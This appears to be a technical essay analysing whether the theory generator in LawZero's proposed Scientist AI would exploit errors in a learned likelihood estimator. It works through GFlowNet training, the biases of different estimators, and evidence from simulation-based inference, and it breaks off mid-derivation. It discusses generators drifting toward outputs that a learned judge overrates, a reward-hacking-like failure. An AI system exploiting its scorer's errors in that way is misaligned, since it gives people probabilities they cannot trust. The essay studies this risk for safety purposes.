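# Theory generators exploiting errors in a learned likelihood estimator

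## How the theory generator is trained, and why its score is an estimate

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act by themselves. Scientist AI would explain observations and attach probabilities to answers without pursuing goals of its own. Its theory generator is a neural network that proposes theories about the world. It is trained to propose a theory more often the simpler the theory is and the better it fits the data. Simplicity is fairly easy to measure, but fit usually isn't, so a second neural network, the likelihood estimator, estimates it and will make mistakes.

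The theory generator may come to favour theories that the estimator overrates. Image generators and language models trained against a learned judge of quality have drifted toward outputs that the judge scores too highly. There is no finished Scientist AI on which to test this. In March 2026, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described the work at LawZero, the research organisation developing the system, as still under way. The available evidence comes from the mathematics of the design and from experiments on related systems.

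### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A theory's prior is the weight it has before anyone looks at the data. In Scientist AI, the prior depends on the theory's length in bits when written in some fixed language, and each extra bit halves it. Bengio and colleagues leave open which language to use. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a theory. Multiplying each theory's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the total over all theories so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over theories that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing the data.

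Likelihoods of real datasets are tiny, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. A difference of one nat means that one likelihood is about 2.72 times the other, and it equals about 1.44 bits. A theory that fits the data one nat better than its rival can therefore be about 1.44 bits longer and still have the same score.

Suppose there are only three theories.

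| Theory | Prior | True log-likelihood (nats) | Prior × likelihood, in units of e⁻²⁰ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −20 | 0.6 | 84.4% |
| B | 0.3 | −21 | 0.1104 | 15.5% |
| C | 0.1 | −26 | 0.0002 | 0.03% |

B has half the prior of A, as if its description were one bit longer, and it fits the data one nat worse, so it is well behind A but still plausible. C starts with a tenth of the total weight but loses almost all of it because it fits six nats worse than A, a factor of about 400. Counting prior and likelihood together, C trails A by 7.8 nats.

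Bengio and colleagues want their system to keep both A and B instead of picking only the best theory, A. If B implies that an action is dangerous and A does not, the probability of harm should reflect both theories in proportion to their weights. The network that answers questions, which they call the inference machine, therefore approximates a weighted average over theories, and the accuracy of that average depends on the accuracy of the weights.

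### Learning to sample in proportion to a reward

One can fill in a table for three theories but not for every theory expressible in English or computer code, so the generator has to learn to produce theories with the right frequencies without listing them. Bengio and colleagues have in mind using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to do this. A GFlowNet is a neural network that learns to build objects step by step, so that it produces each finished object with probability proportional to a given number, called the object's reward.

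Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) explain the idea with Lego. The network starts with no blocks and adds one at a time until it selects an exit action. The finished construction gets a higher reward the more it looks like a boat. The aim is to sample from all the boat-like constructions, with better ones coming up more often, rather than to find the single best boat. If the blocks are pieces of a theory and the reward is prior times likelihood, the same procedure samples from the posterior.

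There are several training rules for GFlowNets. The one that Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced is probably the easiest to read. Take one complete building sequence τ that ends in the object x. In logarithms, its loss is

L(τ) = [ log Z + log F(τ) − log R(x) − log B(τ | x) ]²

F(τ) is the probability that the current network takes exactly the sequence of steps τ, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual steps. R(x) is the reward of the finished object x. Z is a single number that the network learns during training to estimate the total reward of all possible objects. The same object can often be built in many orders. For instance, the edges of a five-edge graph can be added in 120 orders. B(τ | x) divides the credit for x among those orders, and its values for a given x add up to one. If a theory is a text written from left to right,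 there is only one order, so B equals one and the last term vanishes.

For example, theory A in the table has a log reward of −20.51 (the log of 0.6, minus 20), and the log of the total reward of all three theories is −20.34. Suppose the network has learned Z correctly but generates A only half the time. The bracket is then −20.34 − 0.69 + 20.51 = −0.52, and the loss is 0.27. Gradient descent raises the probability of A, and the loss for A reaches zero when that probability is 84.4%.

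Training repeats a short loop. The network builds an object using its current step probabilities, or a flattened version of them to explore more widely. The training program then gets the object's reward from the reward function, computes the loss, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. Unlike the usual training of image or text generators, this requires no examples of good theories.

Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero for every complete sequence and every reward is positive, the network samples exactly in proportion to the reward. Zero loss means that Z × F(τ) = R(x) × B(τ | x). When both sides are summed over all the sequences that end in x, the F terms add up to P(x), the overall probability of producing x, and the B terms add up to one, which leaves Z × P(x) = R(x).

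That derivation holds wherever R came from. Zero loss yields the true posterior if R is the true prior times the true likelihood, but if the likelihood is wrong, the generator exactly matches a wrong distribution. In the Lego tutorial, Bengio and colleagues observe that the quality of a GFlowNet depends on how much computing power is available for querying the reward, and that the real danger is underfitting, meaning that the network has not yet matched its reward closely enough. That seems right for an exact reward, but when the reward is an estimate, reducing underfitting brings the generator closer to the estimate, including its errors.

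The field has used estimated rewards almost from the beginning. Whitammer and colleagues describe an early application in which the network assembled molecules from building blocks, and the reward was an estimate of how strongly each molecule would bind to a protein. Chemists can tolerate some error in that estimate because they can make the candidates and discard the failures, but sampling theories for a posterior has no built-in step for discarding bad ones.

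### Why the likelihood needs an estimator

The first GFlowNets for causal discovery used only families of theories whose likelihood has a formula. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022), Deleu, Góis and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to sample Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. The GFlowNet began with no arrows and added them one at a time, skipping any that would close a loop. The reward was the prior of the diagram times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all possible strengths of the dependences. When the dependences are linear with Gaussian noise, this average has an exact formula, called the BGe score. A similar formula, the BDe score, covers discrete variables. The logarithm of either score is a sum of terms, one for each variable, so adding an arrow changes only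 one term and the score is quick to update.

Because their score was exact, Deleu and colleagues could also check their sampler against exact probabilities. Five variables allow only 29,281 possible diagrams, so they scored every one for each of 20 randomly generated networks, with 100 data points per network. The GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and paths correlated strongly with the exact ones.

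A harder test used measurements of proteins in T-cells, some of them taken after experimenters had disturbed the cells with chemicals. The GFlowNet scored 0.700 on a standard measure of how well it ranked the accepted arrows above the others. The exact posterior scored 0.816, which Deleu and colleagues treat as the ceiling for any approximation. So a sampler can fall short even when no neural network estimates its score. Errors in a learned score would add to that shortfall, but these experiments cannot show by how much. Much of the later work has the same limitation. For example, *gfnx* (2025), a software library for GFlowNets, still uses closed-form scores in its structure-learning benchmark, where the exact posterior is again available for comparison.

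*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) lists only a few classes of models that have a closed form, though. To avoid needing one, its GFlowNet samples the diagram and then its parameters. A theory now consists of a diagram plus all the numbers needed to make predictions from it, so there is nothing left to average over, and the likelihood is easy to compute even when neural networks describe the dependences. The only approximation in the reward is the option to use a random batch of the data instead of the whole when the dataset is large.

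This works as long as the sampled object can contain everything that the likelihood depends on. A broad theory of the world cannot do that. It covers some variables and leaves out others, and so do the data. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. Say a theory describes how rain wets lawns, and the data record that a certain lawn was wet. To find the probability of that record under the theory, one has to go through the things that neither of them mentions, such as whether someone turned on the sprinklers, and add up the possibilities:

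P(data | h) = Σ P(data | z, h) × P(z | h)

Here h is the theory and z runs over every combination of values of the unstated variables. Summing over z is called marginalization. Fifty unstated yes-or-no variables give about 10¹⁵ combinations. The generator could in principle sample z too, as in the 2023 method, but then each theory would have to include all the unstated details of the situations it applies to.

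Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine, the network that answers questions, could also estimate the likelihood. It is designed to approximate sums of this kind, because answering almost any question involves averaging over things the question leaves out. They expect that in this role it would underrate theories that take a lot of computation to use. The two networks would also depend on each other, because the inference machine learns largely from synthetic data that the sampled theories generate, and its likelihood estimates would help determine which theories the generator samples.

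The estimates would have to be very accurate, because theories can agree on almost everything about a dataset and differ by a few nats overall, and those few nats determine the posterior. In the protein data, the best group of diagrams that a standard search algorithm found for 853 undisturbed cells had a log score of about −10,716. An error of one part in a thousand on a score of that size is nearly 11 nats. If the error affected one diagram but not its rivals, it would multiply that diagram's weight by roughly 45,000.

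The 2025 proposal relies heavily on a guarantee that more computing power brings the system reliably closer to the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that this holds because the training objective has a unique optimum, which is the right answer. Their argument about the generator takes the reward as given. Once the reward contains an estimate, the estimator has to converge too, even if the generator is perfectly trained. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finite training leaves errors in both networks. They also note that researchers have so far tried these sampling methods only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to write.

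### Predictor and Explainer

Bengio's essay *AI Scientists*, which predates the 2025 proposal, already divided the work between two networks. One samples theories from the posterior, and the other learns to answer questions from the first alone. LawZero's 2026 papers keep two networks but rely more on the one that assigns probabilities.

In their March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues describe a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". The generator proposes hypotheses, arguments and causal claims, and the estimator supplies probabilities. Only the estimator has to meet the strict requirements of neutrality, because in their view nobody needs to trust the generator. A few months later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where the estimator is called the Predictor and the generator is called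 the Explainer.

The Predictor takes in a statement and any context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. The Predictor can respond directly or with help from the Explainer, which first proposes a small set of latent statements. These are statements whose truth nobody has observed but which might help explain the matter. The Explainer may also propose how they are related, for instance as a chain of causes. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the latent statements, and the system draws truth values using those probabilities. Given those values, the Predictor estimates the probability of the original statement. The system repeats this with several sets of latent statements and averages the results to get the final answer.

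The Explainer's proposals also help train the Predictor on claims whose truth does not appear in the data. For example, when the data contain someone's assertion, the Explainer must include a latent statement about whether the assertion is true.

The Explainer is the closest counterpart to the theory generator and the Predictor to the likelihood estimator, but an explanation in the 2026 design may be only a few statements about one query rather than a theory of the world. The scoring also differs. In the 2025 design, one could compute the prior by counting bits, and only the likelihood was an estimate. In the 2026 design, a prior that favours short descriptions helps define the ideal posterior, but all the probabilities the system uses come from the Predictor. Errors in its estimates could therefore affect how an explanation is scored for simplicity as well as for fit.

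Much of this exists so far only as requirements. Bengio and colleagues say that contextualization, LawZero's term for sorting the training data into established facts and records of who claimed what, is "specified solely at the level of requirements". For the Predictor, they require a training objective that has the true posterior as its unique minimum, gives appreciable weight to questions about safety, and does not reward or penalise the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. These conditions narrow the choice of objective but do not fix a single one. They define the Explainer as a trained network that proposes relevant latent statements, without fixing a training loss in the definition. The Explainer might learn to sample in proportion to a score, as a GFlowNet does, or in some other way, and the risk of exploitation could well depend on which. Their main safety theorem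 does not settle the matter either, because it covers Predictors whose errors line up to make serious harm more likely and leaves out harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

### The argument in five premises

The score error ε(h) of a theory h is its estimated log-likelihood minus its true log-likelihood, in nats. A theory is overrated if its score error is high relative to those of its rivals. The definition is relative because an error shared equally by all theories cancels when their weights are scaled to add up to one. Exploitation means that score errors lead the generator to give overrated theories more probability than the true posterior does. The term does not imply that the network intends this.

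The case for expecting exploitation, and for worrying about it, then has five premises.

1. The estimator overrates some theories. It is hard to see how a network of finite size could avoid this altogether, but the size of the errors matters, and so does whether they fall on theories that were already close to competitive.

2. The theory generator can reach those theories. An overrated theory that the generator never writes down does no damage. The space of possible theories is vast, and training visits very little of it.

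3. Training or sampling gives them excess probability. A generator that matched its reward perfectly would pass on each score error as it stands. Whether an imperfect one, or one with a different training objective, would enlarge the errors or dampen them is a separate issue.

4. Nothing removes that excess. Further training of the estimator might do so, and so might a check against data that played no part in the scoring.

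5. The excess changes answers that matter. If an overrated theory makes the same predictions as its better-supported rivals, an average over theories comes out the same whichever of them holds the weight.

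## When a likelihood estimate is wrong, and in which direction

An estimator can overrate a theory only if the theory has a true likelihood to compare the estimate with. In some systems, the only likelihood is the network's output.

In a variational autoencoder, a network called the decoder takes in a hidden code and outputs a probability for every possible piece of data. The decoder is the theory, and it has no meaning beyond those probabilities, so its likelihood for a given code is correct by definition. Errors arise only from approximating the average over all codes. A theory in English or mathematics, however, has a meaning of its own. "Seeds grow when watered" implies certain things about a garden whether or not a network has ever processed the sentence, so a network's estimate of how well it fits the data can be wrong.

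*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) presents a hard case. In its system, one language model proposes hypotheses about a small text game in which players water seeds and feed the plants to animals. Another copy of the model predicts what happens next, with the hypotheses in its prompt. The score of a set of hypotheses is the total log-probability that this second copy gives to the observed outcomes. The program always accepts a revision that scores better, and accepts one that scores d nats worse with probability e⁻ᵈ. This resembles a theory generator with a likelihood estimator and a uniform prior.

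Levy and colleagues say that they want theories that improve the model's predictions "instead of producing correct theories". The score measures only that improvement, so it cannot be wrong by their standard, but it was probably wrong quite often if the hypotheses are judged by what they mean. In one example where a plant should grow, the accepted hypotheses raised the log-likelihood of every possible outcome, including the incorrect ones, though the correct outcome remained the most likely. This can happen because a language model also gives some probability to text that the game would never print. A hypothesis that quotes a line from the game can therefore raise the score by showing the model the game's phrasing, whatever it says about plants, and many of the accepted hypotheses quoted such lines.

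Levy and colleagues then changed the phrasing of the game's observations. With the best-chosen training data, the model's top three predictions had included the correct outcome for growing a plant 94% of the time, but after the rewording this fell to zero. Some of that drop may not be score error, because the model was small (Phi-3-mini) and may have failed to apply a good hypothesis to unfamiliar wording.

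Scientist AI's theories must be about the world, because people would act on the resulting probabilities. So the true likelihood in ε(h) must be the probability the theory assigns to the data when read as its language defines it. For a loose English theory, this may not be a single number. "Seeds grow when watered" doesn't specify how many will sprout within a week, so a range of likelihoods is defensible, and an estimate is clearly wrong only when it falls outside that range.

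### Estimates that lean low

How an estimator gets its number largely determines which way it can go wrong.

| Kind of estimate | How it gets the number | Direction of error in the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | Exact formula | None, if the theory meets the formula's assumptions |
| Unbiased Monte Carlo | Average over random draws of the unstated variables | Too low on average, and rarely much too high |
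| Variational lower bound | Approximate distribution over the unstated variables | Never too high, apart from sampling noise |
| Direct neural prediction | Output of a trained network | Either way |
| Classifier | Ratio of probabilities, taken from the classifier's output | Either way |

The simplest Monte Carlo method draws values of the unstated variables z from the theory's own distribution P(z | h), computes P(data | z, h) for each draw, and takes the average. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many runs it averages out to the true likelihood, though any single run may be far off. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) describes this method and better ones, such as annealed importance sampling, which moves from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions. These better methods also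 give unbiased estimates that are never negative.

Two limits on the score error follow from those properties. Call the true likelihood L and the estimate L̂, so that ε = log L̂ − log L. Markov's inequality holds that a quantity that is never negative can't exceed a large multiple of its own mean very often, because those cases alone would pull the mean up too far. Since the mean of L̂ is L,

P(ε ≥ b) = P(L̂ ≥ eᵇ L) ≤ E[L̂] / (eᵇ L) = e⁻ᵇ

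The chance of overrating a theory by 3 nats or more is thus at most 5%, and by 10 nats or more at most one in 22,000. Jensen's inequality gives the second limit. The graph of the logarithm bends downward, so the average of the logs can't be higher than the log of the average:

E[ε] = E[log L̂] − log L ≤ log E[L̂] − log L = 0

Suppose a theory has 1,000 equally likely hidden configurations. One of them gives the data a probability of 0.5 and the others give it one in a million, so the true likelihood is about 0.0005. An estimator that draws ten configurations misses the good one 99% of the time and returns one in a million, which is 6.2 nats too low. About 1% of the time it draws the good one and returns roughly 0.05, which is 4.6 nats too high. Markov's bound on the probability of overestimating by at least 4.6 nats is also 1%, so the bound is nearly tight here. The average error is −6.1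 nats.

If the estimator scores 1,000 theories of this kind, all with the same true likelihood, about ten will get a lucky draw and score 10.8 nats above the rest, a factor of 50,000 in estimated likelihood. So an estimator that nearly always errs low can still overrate some theories relative to others if its errors are uneven. These errors are random, so a second run would probably favour a different ten.

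With a variational lower bound the unevenness is systematic. The method replaces the true distribution of the hidden variables given the data with a simpler one, q(z), and computes a quantity that satisfies

log P(data | h) = bound + KL( q(z) ‖ P(z | data, h) )

The last term is a KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the bound never exceeds the log-likelihood. But this gap between them is small for a theory whose hidden variables are easy to approximate, and may be large for one whose hidden variables depend on each other in complicated ways. If the gaps are 1 nat and 9 nats, the first theory is overrated by 8 nats relative to the second, and rerunning the calculation with the same family of approximations won't fix this.

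Grosse and colleagues also describe the harmonic mean estimator, an unbiased method that overestimates the log-likelihood on average. It draws samples from the posterior and averages one divided by the likelihood. This average is an unbiased estimate of 1/L, so both inequalities reverse, and large underestimates are rare rather than large overestimates.

LawZero's 2026 design also uses Monte Carlo averaging because, as Bengio and colleagues note, an exact sum over all possible latent statements is intractable. With more draws, the average approaches the answer that the Predictor's probabilities imply for the statements the Explainer proposed. Markov's inequality bounds the sampling noise around that answer, but not how far the answer is from the truth.

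### Estimates that err either way

A network that outputs a probability directly has no averaging step to bias its estimate downward. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent language models for a related error. Each item gave the model records, such as the track records of several news sources or an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of an event, the probability of each state of a hidden variable (such as whether a source is careful), and the probability of the event given each state. The first answer should equal the sum, over the hidden states, of each state's probability times the event's probability given that state.

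The models' direct answers often didn't match the sum, and they erred in different directions. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. On average, direct answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 were 0.14 above the sum, those from DeepSeek V4-Pro were 0.08 above it, and those from Gemini 3.8 Flash were 0.11 below it. On claims made up of several linked parts, with the evidence given only in words, Gemini's answers were 0.32 below. Most of the lasting inconsistency varied from item to item, though, which would make some theories overrated relative to others.

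Summing over the hidden states was sometimes less accurate than asking for a direct answer. On the items where Gemini was most inconsistent, its direct answers tended to be further from the truth, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the sums were. Consistent answers could also be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap between its two answers, 0.08, but its direct answers were still 0.34 from the truth on average. None of these models had received LawZero's planned training, which penalises inconsistent probabilities, and the questions were about small sets of records rather than theories of the world. So the study is good evidence that direct predictions can err in both directions, but it doesn't show how large a trained Predictor's errors would be.

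Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate random error from systematic error. GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gap mostly varied with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would shrink it, but much of Gemini's persisted across wordings.

The difference between the two kinds of error grows with the amount of data. Suppose an estimator is off by 0.1 nat on each of the 853 undisturbed T-cells in the protein dataset. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 3 nats. If they all have the same sign, the total is 85 nats, which would decide the posterior if the error affected only some of the theories.

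A classifier can replace a direct estimate of the likelihood. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method, neural ratio estimation. It trains a network on pairs, each made up of a theory's parameters and a dataset. In half of the pairs, which are the genuine ones, a simulator produced the data from those parameters. In the other half, the parameters and data are unrelated. The network learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart. For a perfect classifier, the log-odds that a pair is genuine equal log [ P(data | h) / P(data) ]. P(data) is the same for every theory, so it cancels when comparing theories on the same data, and the classifier's log-odds can be used in place of the log-likelihood.

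These log-odds can be off in either direction. *Neural Likelihood Surfaces for Spatial Processes with Computationally Intensive or Intractable Likelihoods* (2023) compares a classifier's estimates with exact likelihoods for a model of spatial data. It reports that the raw classifier was overconfident, which made the region of high likelihood too small. After a standard correction, the region was slightly too large.

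Classifiers also estimate large ratios poorly. A genuine pair with log-odds of 10 has a classification loss of only 0.00005, and raising the log-odds to 15 removes nearly all of that. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct a 5-nat error at that level, although 5 nats change a theory's weight by a factor of about 150. Kucharský, Habermann and colleagues (2025) found something similar with two models of how people make quick decisions, in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*. When the evidence was strong, their classifier gave the right model a probability close to 1 but got the ratio of the two likelihoods wrong.

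### Theories that are costly to reason with

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to underestimate the likelihood of theories that take a lot of computation to use. Such a theory is often very detailed and gives high probability to only a few configurations of the observed variables. A crude approximation made with limited computing power will tend to miss those configurations.

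Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with physics and chemistry. The equations of quantum physics can in principle predict a molecule's properties, but the calculation is infeasible for large molecules. The inference machine would do better with rougher chemical theories that it can compute with, and for still larger systems it would come to rely on biological ones. They see this as somewhat useful because it leads the system to theories it can use in each domain. They also expect it to penalize theories that need more computation than the data justify.

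The argument works well for an estimator that has to search. In the Monte Carlo example, the theory had one good configuration in 1,000, and ten draws usually missed it. With more computing power, the estimator would find it more often and underrate the theory less. A variational bound behaves similarly when the approximate distribution is too simple to cover the configurations that matter.

When a network predicts the likelihood directly, there is no such search, and the argument covers only half of the cases. Suppose there are 1,000 detailed theories and 1,000 possible outcomes, and each theory favors a different outcome. Each theory gives its favored outcome a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the others, about 0.0001 each. If the network can't do the long calculation needed to work out which outcome a theory favors, the best it can do is output 0.001 for every theory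 and every outcome, which is right on average.

When one of the outcomes occurs, the theory that predicted it has a true likelihood of 0.9, which the network underestimates by 6.8 nats, as Bengio and colleagues would expect. The other 999 theories each have a true likelihood of 0.0001, which the network overestimates by 2.3 nats. These theories are just as hard to reason with, but the network's failure to do the calculation helps them. With equal priors, the right theory should have 90% of the posterior, but the network's scores give it 0.1%.

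If a network's probabilities for a theory sum to one over all possible datasets, and the data really come from that theory, then the average score error is minus the KL divergence from the theory's true distribution to the network's, so it can't be positive. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overrating the theory by b nats or more is at most e⁻ᵇ. A neural likelihood therefore errs low on average when the theory itself produced the data. But a theory generator scores a huge number of false theories on observed data, and neither limit applies to a false theory.

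### Measured errors in simulation-based inference

The closest measurements come from simulation-based inference. Scientists often have a program that simulates what a theory predicts but no formula for the theory's likelihood. They run the simulator many times and train a neural network on the results to estimate the likelihood, the posterior, or a ratio of probabilities.

Hermans and colleagues ran an early large test of how far such networks can be trusted. They trained the networks on seven problems, including an epidemic on a grid, a predator–prey model and the collision of two black holes, using between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. They measured coverage. A method's 95% regions should contain the true parameters 95% of the time, and a lower figure means the method is overconfident. For networks that handle any dataset, they checked this on at least 5,000 new simulations. Other methods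 have to start again for each dataset, so for those they repeated the whole procedure 300 times.

Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, most often when it was trained on few simulations, though training on many did not always prevent it. An overconfident posterior usually means that the estimator scores parameters near its peak too high relative to those further out. Averaging five separately trained networks raised the coverage every time, although some of the averages were still overconfident.

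The simulators in these tests were exactly right, so the errors came from the inference methods alone. The problems had at most three parameters to estimate, far fewer than a theory written in a general language could have. Hermans and colleagues expected similar or stronger overconfidence in larger problems. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) returns to these results and argues that, since perfect approximations are unattainable, researchers should mainly try to avoid overconfidence. Science works by ruling out false hypotheses. An overly cautious method fails to rule out some of them, but an overconfident method may rule out the true hypothesis.

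Comparing separately trained networks can also help to find errors. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, train several networks under identical conditions and measure the KL divergence between their answers. Large divergences can point to too few simulations, randomness in training, or a simulator that doesn't match the real data. A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right, since Grosse and colleagues mention that very different algorithms have agreed closely on a likelihood that was far from the true one. Networks with the same design and training data seem even more likely to share a systematic error.

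A network's errors get worse when the theory or the data it scores is unlike its training set. *Neural Surrogate HMC* (2024), which uses a learned likelihood to guide a sampler, predicts that accuracy will degrade for parameters far from those in the training simulations. A generator that invents new theories will often put the network in that position. The data may also be unfamiliar, because a false theory's simulations don't look like real data. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) reports an experiment with the Ricker model of animal populations in which a 10% mismatch was enough to pull a neural likelihood's posterior away from the true parameters.

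Kucharský, Habermann and colleagues point out that the estimates are least trustworthy for theories that fit badly, yet a fair comparison needs accurate estimates for those theories too. They compared two simple models for which the exact answer was known, one centred on −2 and the other on +2 in each of ten dimensions, using data centred anywhere from −10 to +10. When they trained a separate network for each model, every dataset was unlike the training data of at least one network, and the estimated ratios were extremely inaccurate. Their plots compress errors beyond 100 nats in either direction. Without extra training, a classifier trained on both models did best, but it too got worse on data far from both. Because there were only two models, underrating one had the same effect on the ratio as overrating the other.

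In a companion study of the same title, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested the networks on two real datasets, the reaction times of 17 people deciding whether strings of letters were words, and air travel to the United States from 15 European countries. They checked the results against bridge sampling, a slow but very accurate method. Without extra training, the networks underestimated the likelihoods in both datasets. One version used an exact formula for the likelihood at given parameter values. Its estimate is the average of log prior plus log likelihood minus the network's log posterior, over parameters drawn from the network. This is a variational lower bound, so that version can only underestimate. A version that also learned the likelihood can err in either direction, but it too gave underestimates for the reaction times.

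A model's overall likelihood is the same whatever parameter values are used to calculate it. The extra training penalises the network when this number varies, and it can use real data. With the exact likelihood formula, the estimates became nearly perfect for the datasets included in the training, and better but still imperfect for the others. With a learned likelihood, the reaction-time estimates didn't improve. Kucharský, Habermann and colleagues explain that two learned networks can be consistent with each other and both be wrong.

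Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) report a more favourable result in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*. They train a separate network on each epidemic model's simulations to estimate how probable the observed epidemic is under that model. In simulation experiments, the method could identify incorrect models of transmission. They test each network by having a classifier try to distinguish its samples from the model's simulations. A network that passes is accurate for the sort of data the model produces, but the test gives little evidence of its accuracy on data the model would almost never produce. This limitation matters less for detecting a bad model, which only requires a low estimate, than for comparing two bad models, which requires estimates accurate to within a few nats.

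The system most like a theory generator with a learned likelihood is ModelSMC, which searches for scientific models and is described in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026). A language model writes and revises simulator programs. For each program, a pretrained network uses a set of the program's simulations to estimate the likelihood of the real data. Programs with higher estimates get more weight and more descendants. Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the true posterior, but the proof assumes exact likelihoods, and they acknowledge that the estimates may introduce bias when a program doesn't match reality.

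Wahl and colleagues didn't measure that bias, and their other tests can't reveal it. On a model of how neurons fire, cutting the number of simulations per program from 5,000 to 200 worsened the median score of the best program by about 11 nats. They call the system robust to such changes, which is fair if the aim is to find a decent program. But in a posterior, an 11-nat difference between two theories would make one more than 50,000 times as probable as the other. Some of the 11-nat change in the experiment may be luck in the search, since each median comes from five runs, and the score is itself an estimate. In the main experiment, programs that added a particular slow potassium current ranked first in nine of ten runs. This agreement is good evidence against random error, but all ten runs used the same kind of estimator, and a systematic bias toward that current would have produced the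 same agreement.

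## How score errors change which theories are sampled

Suppose the theory generator is perfectly trained, so that it samples in exact proportion to prior times estimated likelihood. The estimated likelihood is the true likelihood times e^ε(h), where ε(h) is the score error. If p(h) is the true posterior, the generator therefore samples from

q(h) = p(h) × e^ε(h) / K, where K = Σ p(h) × e^ε(h)

and the sum runs over all theories, so K is the average of e^ε(h) under the true posterior. In LawZero's 2026 design, ε(h) would also have to include the Predictor's errors about the prior, but the formula would be the same.

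Score errors change the odds between two theories a and b by a factor of e^(ε(a) − ε(b)), regardless of the errors in other theories' scores. An error that all theories share has no effect, because the normalizing constant K cancels it. A theory becomes more probable if its error is above log K and less probable if it is below.

In the earlier example with theories A, B and C, C is 7.8 nats behind A. Suppose the estimator scores A and B correctly but overrates C.

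| Score error of C (nats) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 15.5% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 15.2% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 41.4% | 7.6% | 51.0% |
| 12 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 98.3% |

An error of 8 nats is just enough to put C ahead of A. If the data consist of 1,000 observations, that is 0.008 nats each, so the estimator only has to overstate the probability of each observation by 0.8%, which would be hard to notice in any single prediction.

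If the estimator underrates C by 8 nats, the sampling probabilities barely change, because C had only 0.03%. If it underrates A by 8 nats instead, B gets 99.6% of the probability. B is then overrated relative to A, even though the estimator has scored B correctly.

The average score error goes up as well. With the 8-nat error on C, it is 0.003 nats under the true posterior, where C almost never comes up, and 4.1 nats under the generator's distribution. Something similar happens with any set of errors. Multiply all the errors by a number t, and let t go from zero, which gives the true posterior, to one, which gives the generator's distribution. If E_t and Var_t are the average and variance at a given t, then

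d/dt E_t[ε] = E_t[ε²] − (E_t[ε])² = Var_t(ε)

A variance can't be negative, so the average error never falls as t grows. It rises unless all theories with nonzero posterior probability have the same error. The total rise equals the KL divergence from p to q plus the KL divergence from q to p. Except in the equal-error case, a perfect sampler exploits score errors to some extent simply because it matches its reward, so the third premise holds for it. The size of the effect depends on how the errors are spread over the theories.

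### Random errors across many theories

Suppose the true posterior is spread over a very large number of theories, and that their score errors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, regardless of how good each theory is. Sampling in proportion to e^ε adds ε to the logarithm of the Gaussian curve:

−(ε − m)² / 2σ² + ε = −(ε − m − σ²)² / 2σ² + constant

The right-hand side is another Gaussian with the same width, centred on m + σ². On average, the estimator therefore overrates the theories that the generator samples by σ² nats more than it overrates theories drawn from the true posterior. The shift is 1 nat when σ is 1 and 9 nats when σ is 3.

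The same shift appears in the statistical literature on samplers that use estimated likelihoods. Doucet, Pitt and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo*, credit it to earlier work by Pitt and others. The likelihood estimate in their paper is unbiased, so when the noise in the log-likelihood estimate is Gaussian with variance σ², that estimate is σ²/2 too low on average, but σ²/2 too high on average among the estimates the sampler keeps.

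A sampler can produce the exact posterior even when its scores contain random errors, as *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations* (Andrieu and Roberts, 2009) shows in general form. As in WorldLLM, the sampler proposes one new theory at a time and accepts or rejects it by comparing its score with the current theory's. Each score uses an unbiased likelihood estimate made from random draws, and the sampler keeps the current theory's estimate until it moves to another theory. If that estimate happens to be far too high, nearly every proposal looks worse, so the sampler can stay on the same theory for a long time. *On the efficiency of pseudo-marginal random walk Metropolis algorithms* (2013) calls such a run of rejections a "sticky patch", and the review *MCMC for State Space models* (2025) describes the same problem.

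But the same theory gets unlucky draws too, and then the sampler leaves it quickly or never moves to it at all. The sampler visits each combination of a theory h and a set of random draws u with probability

p(h) × P(u) × L̂(h, u) / L(h)

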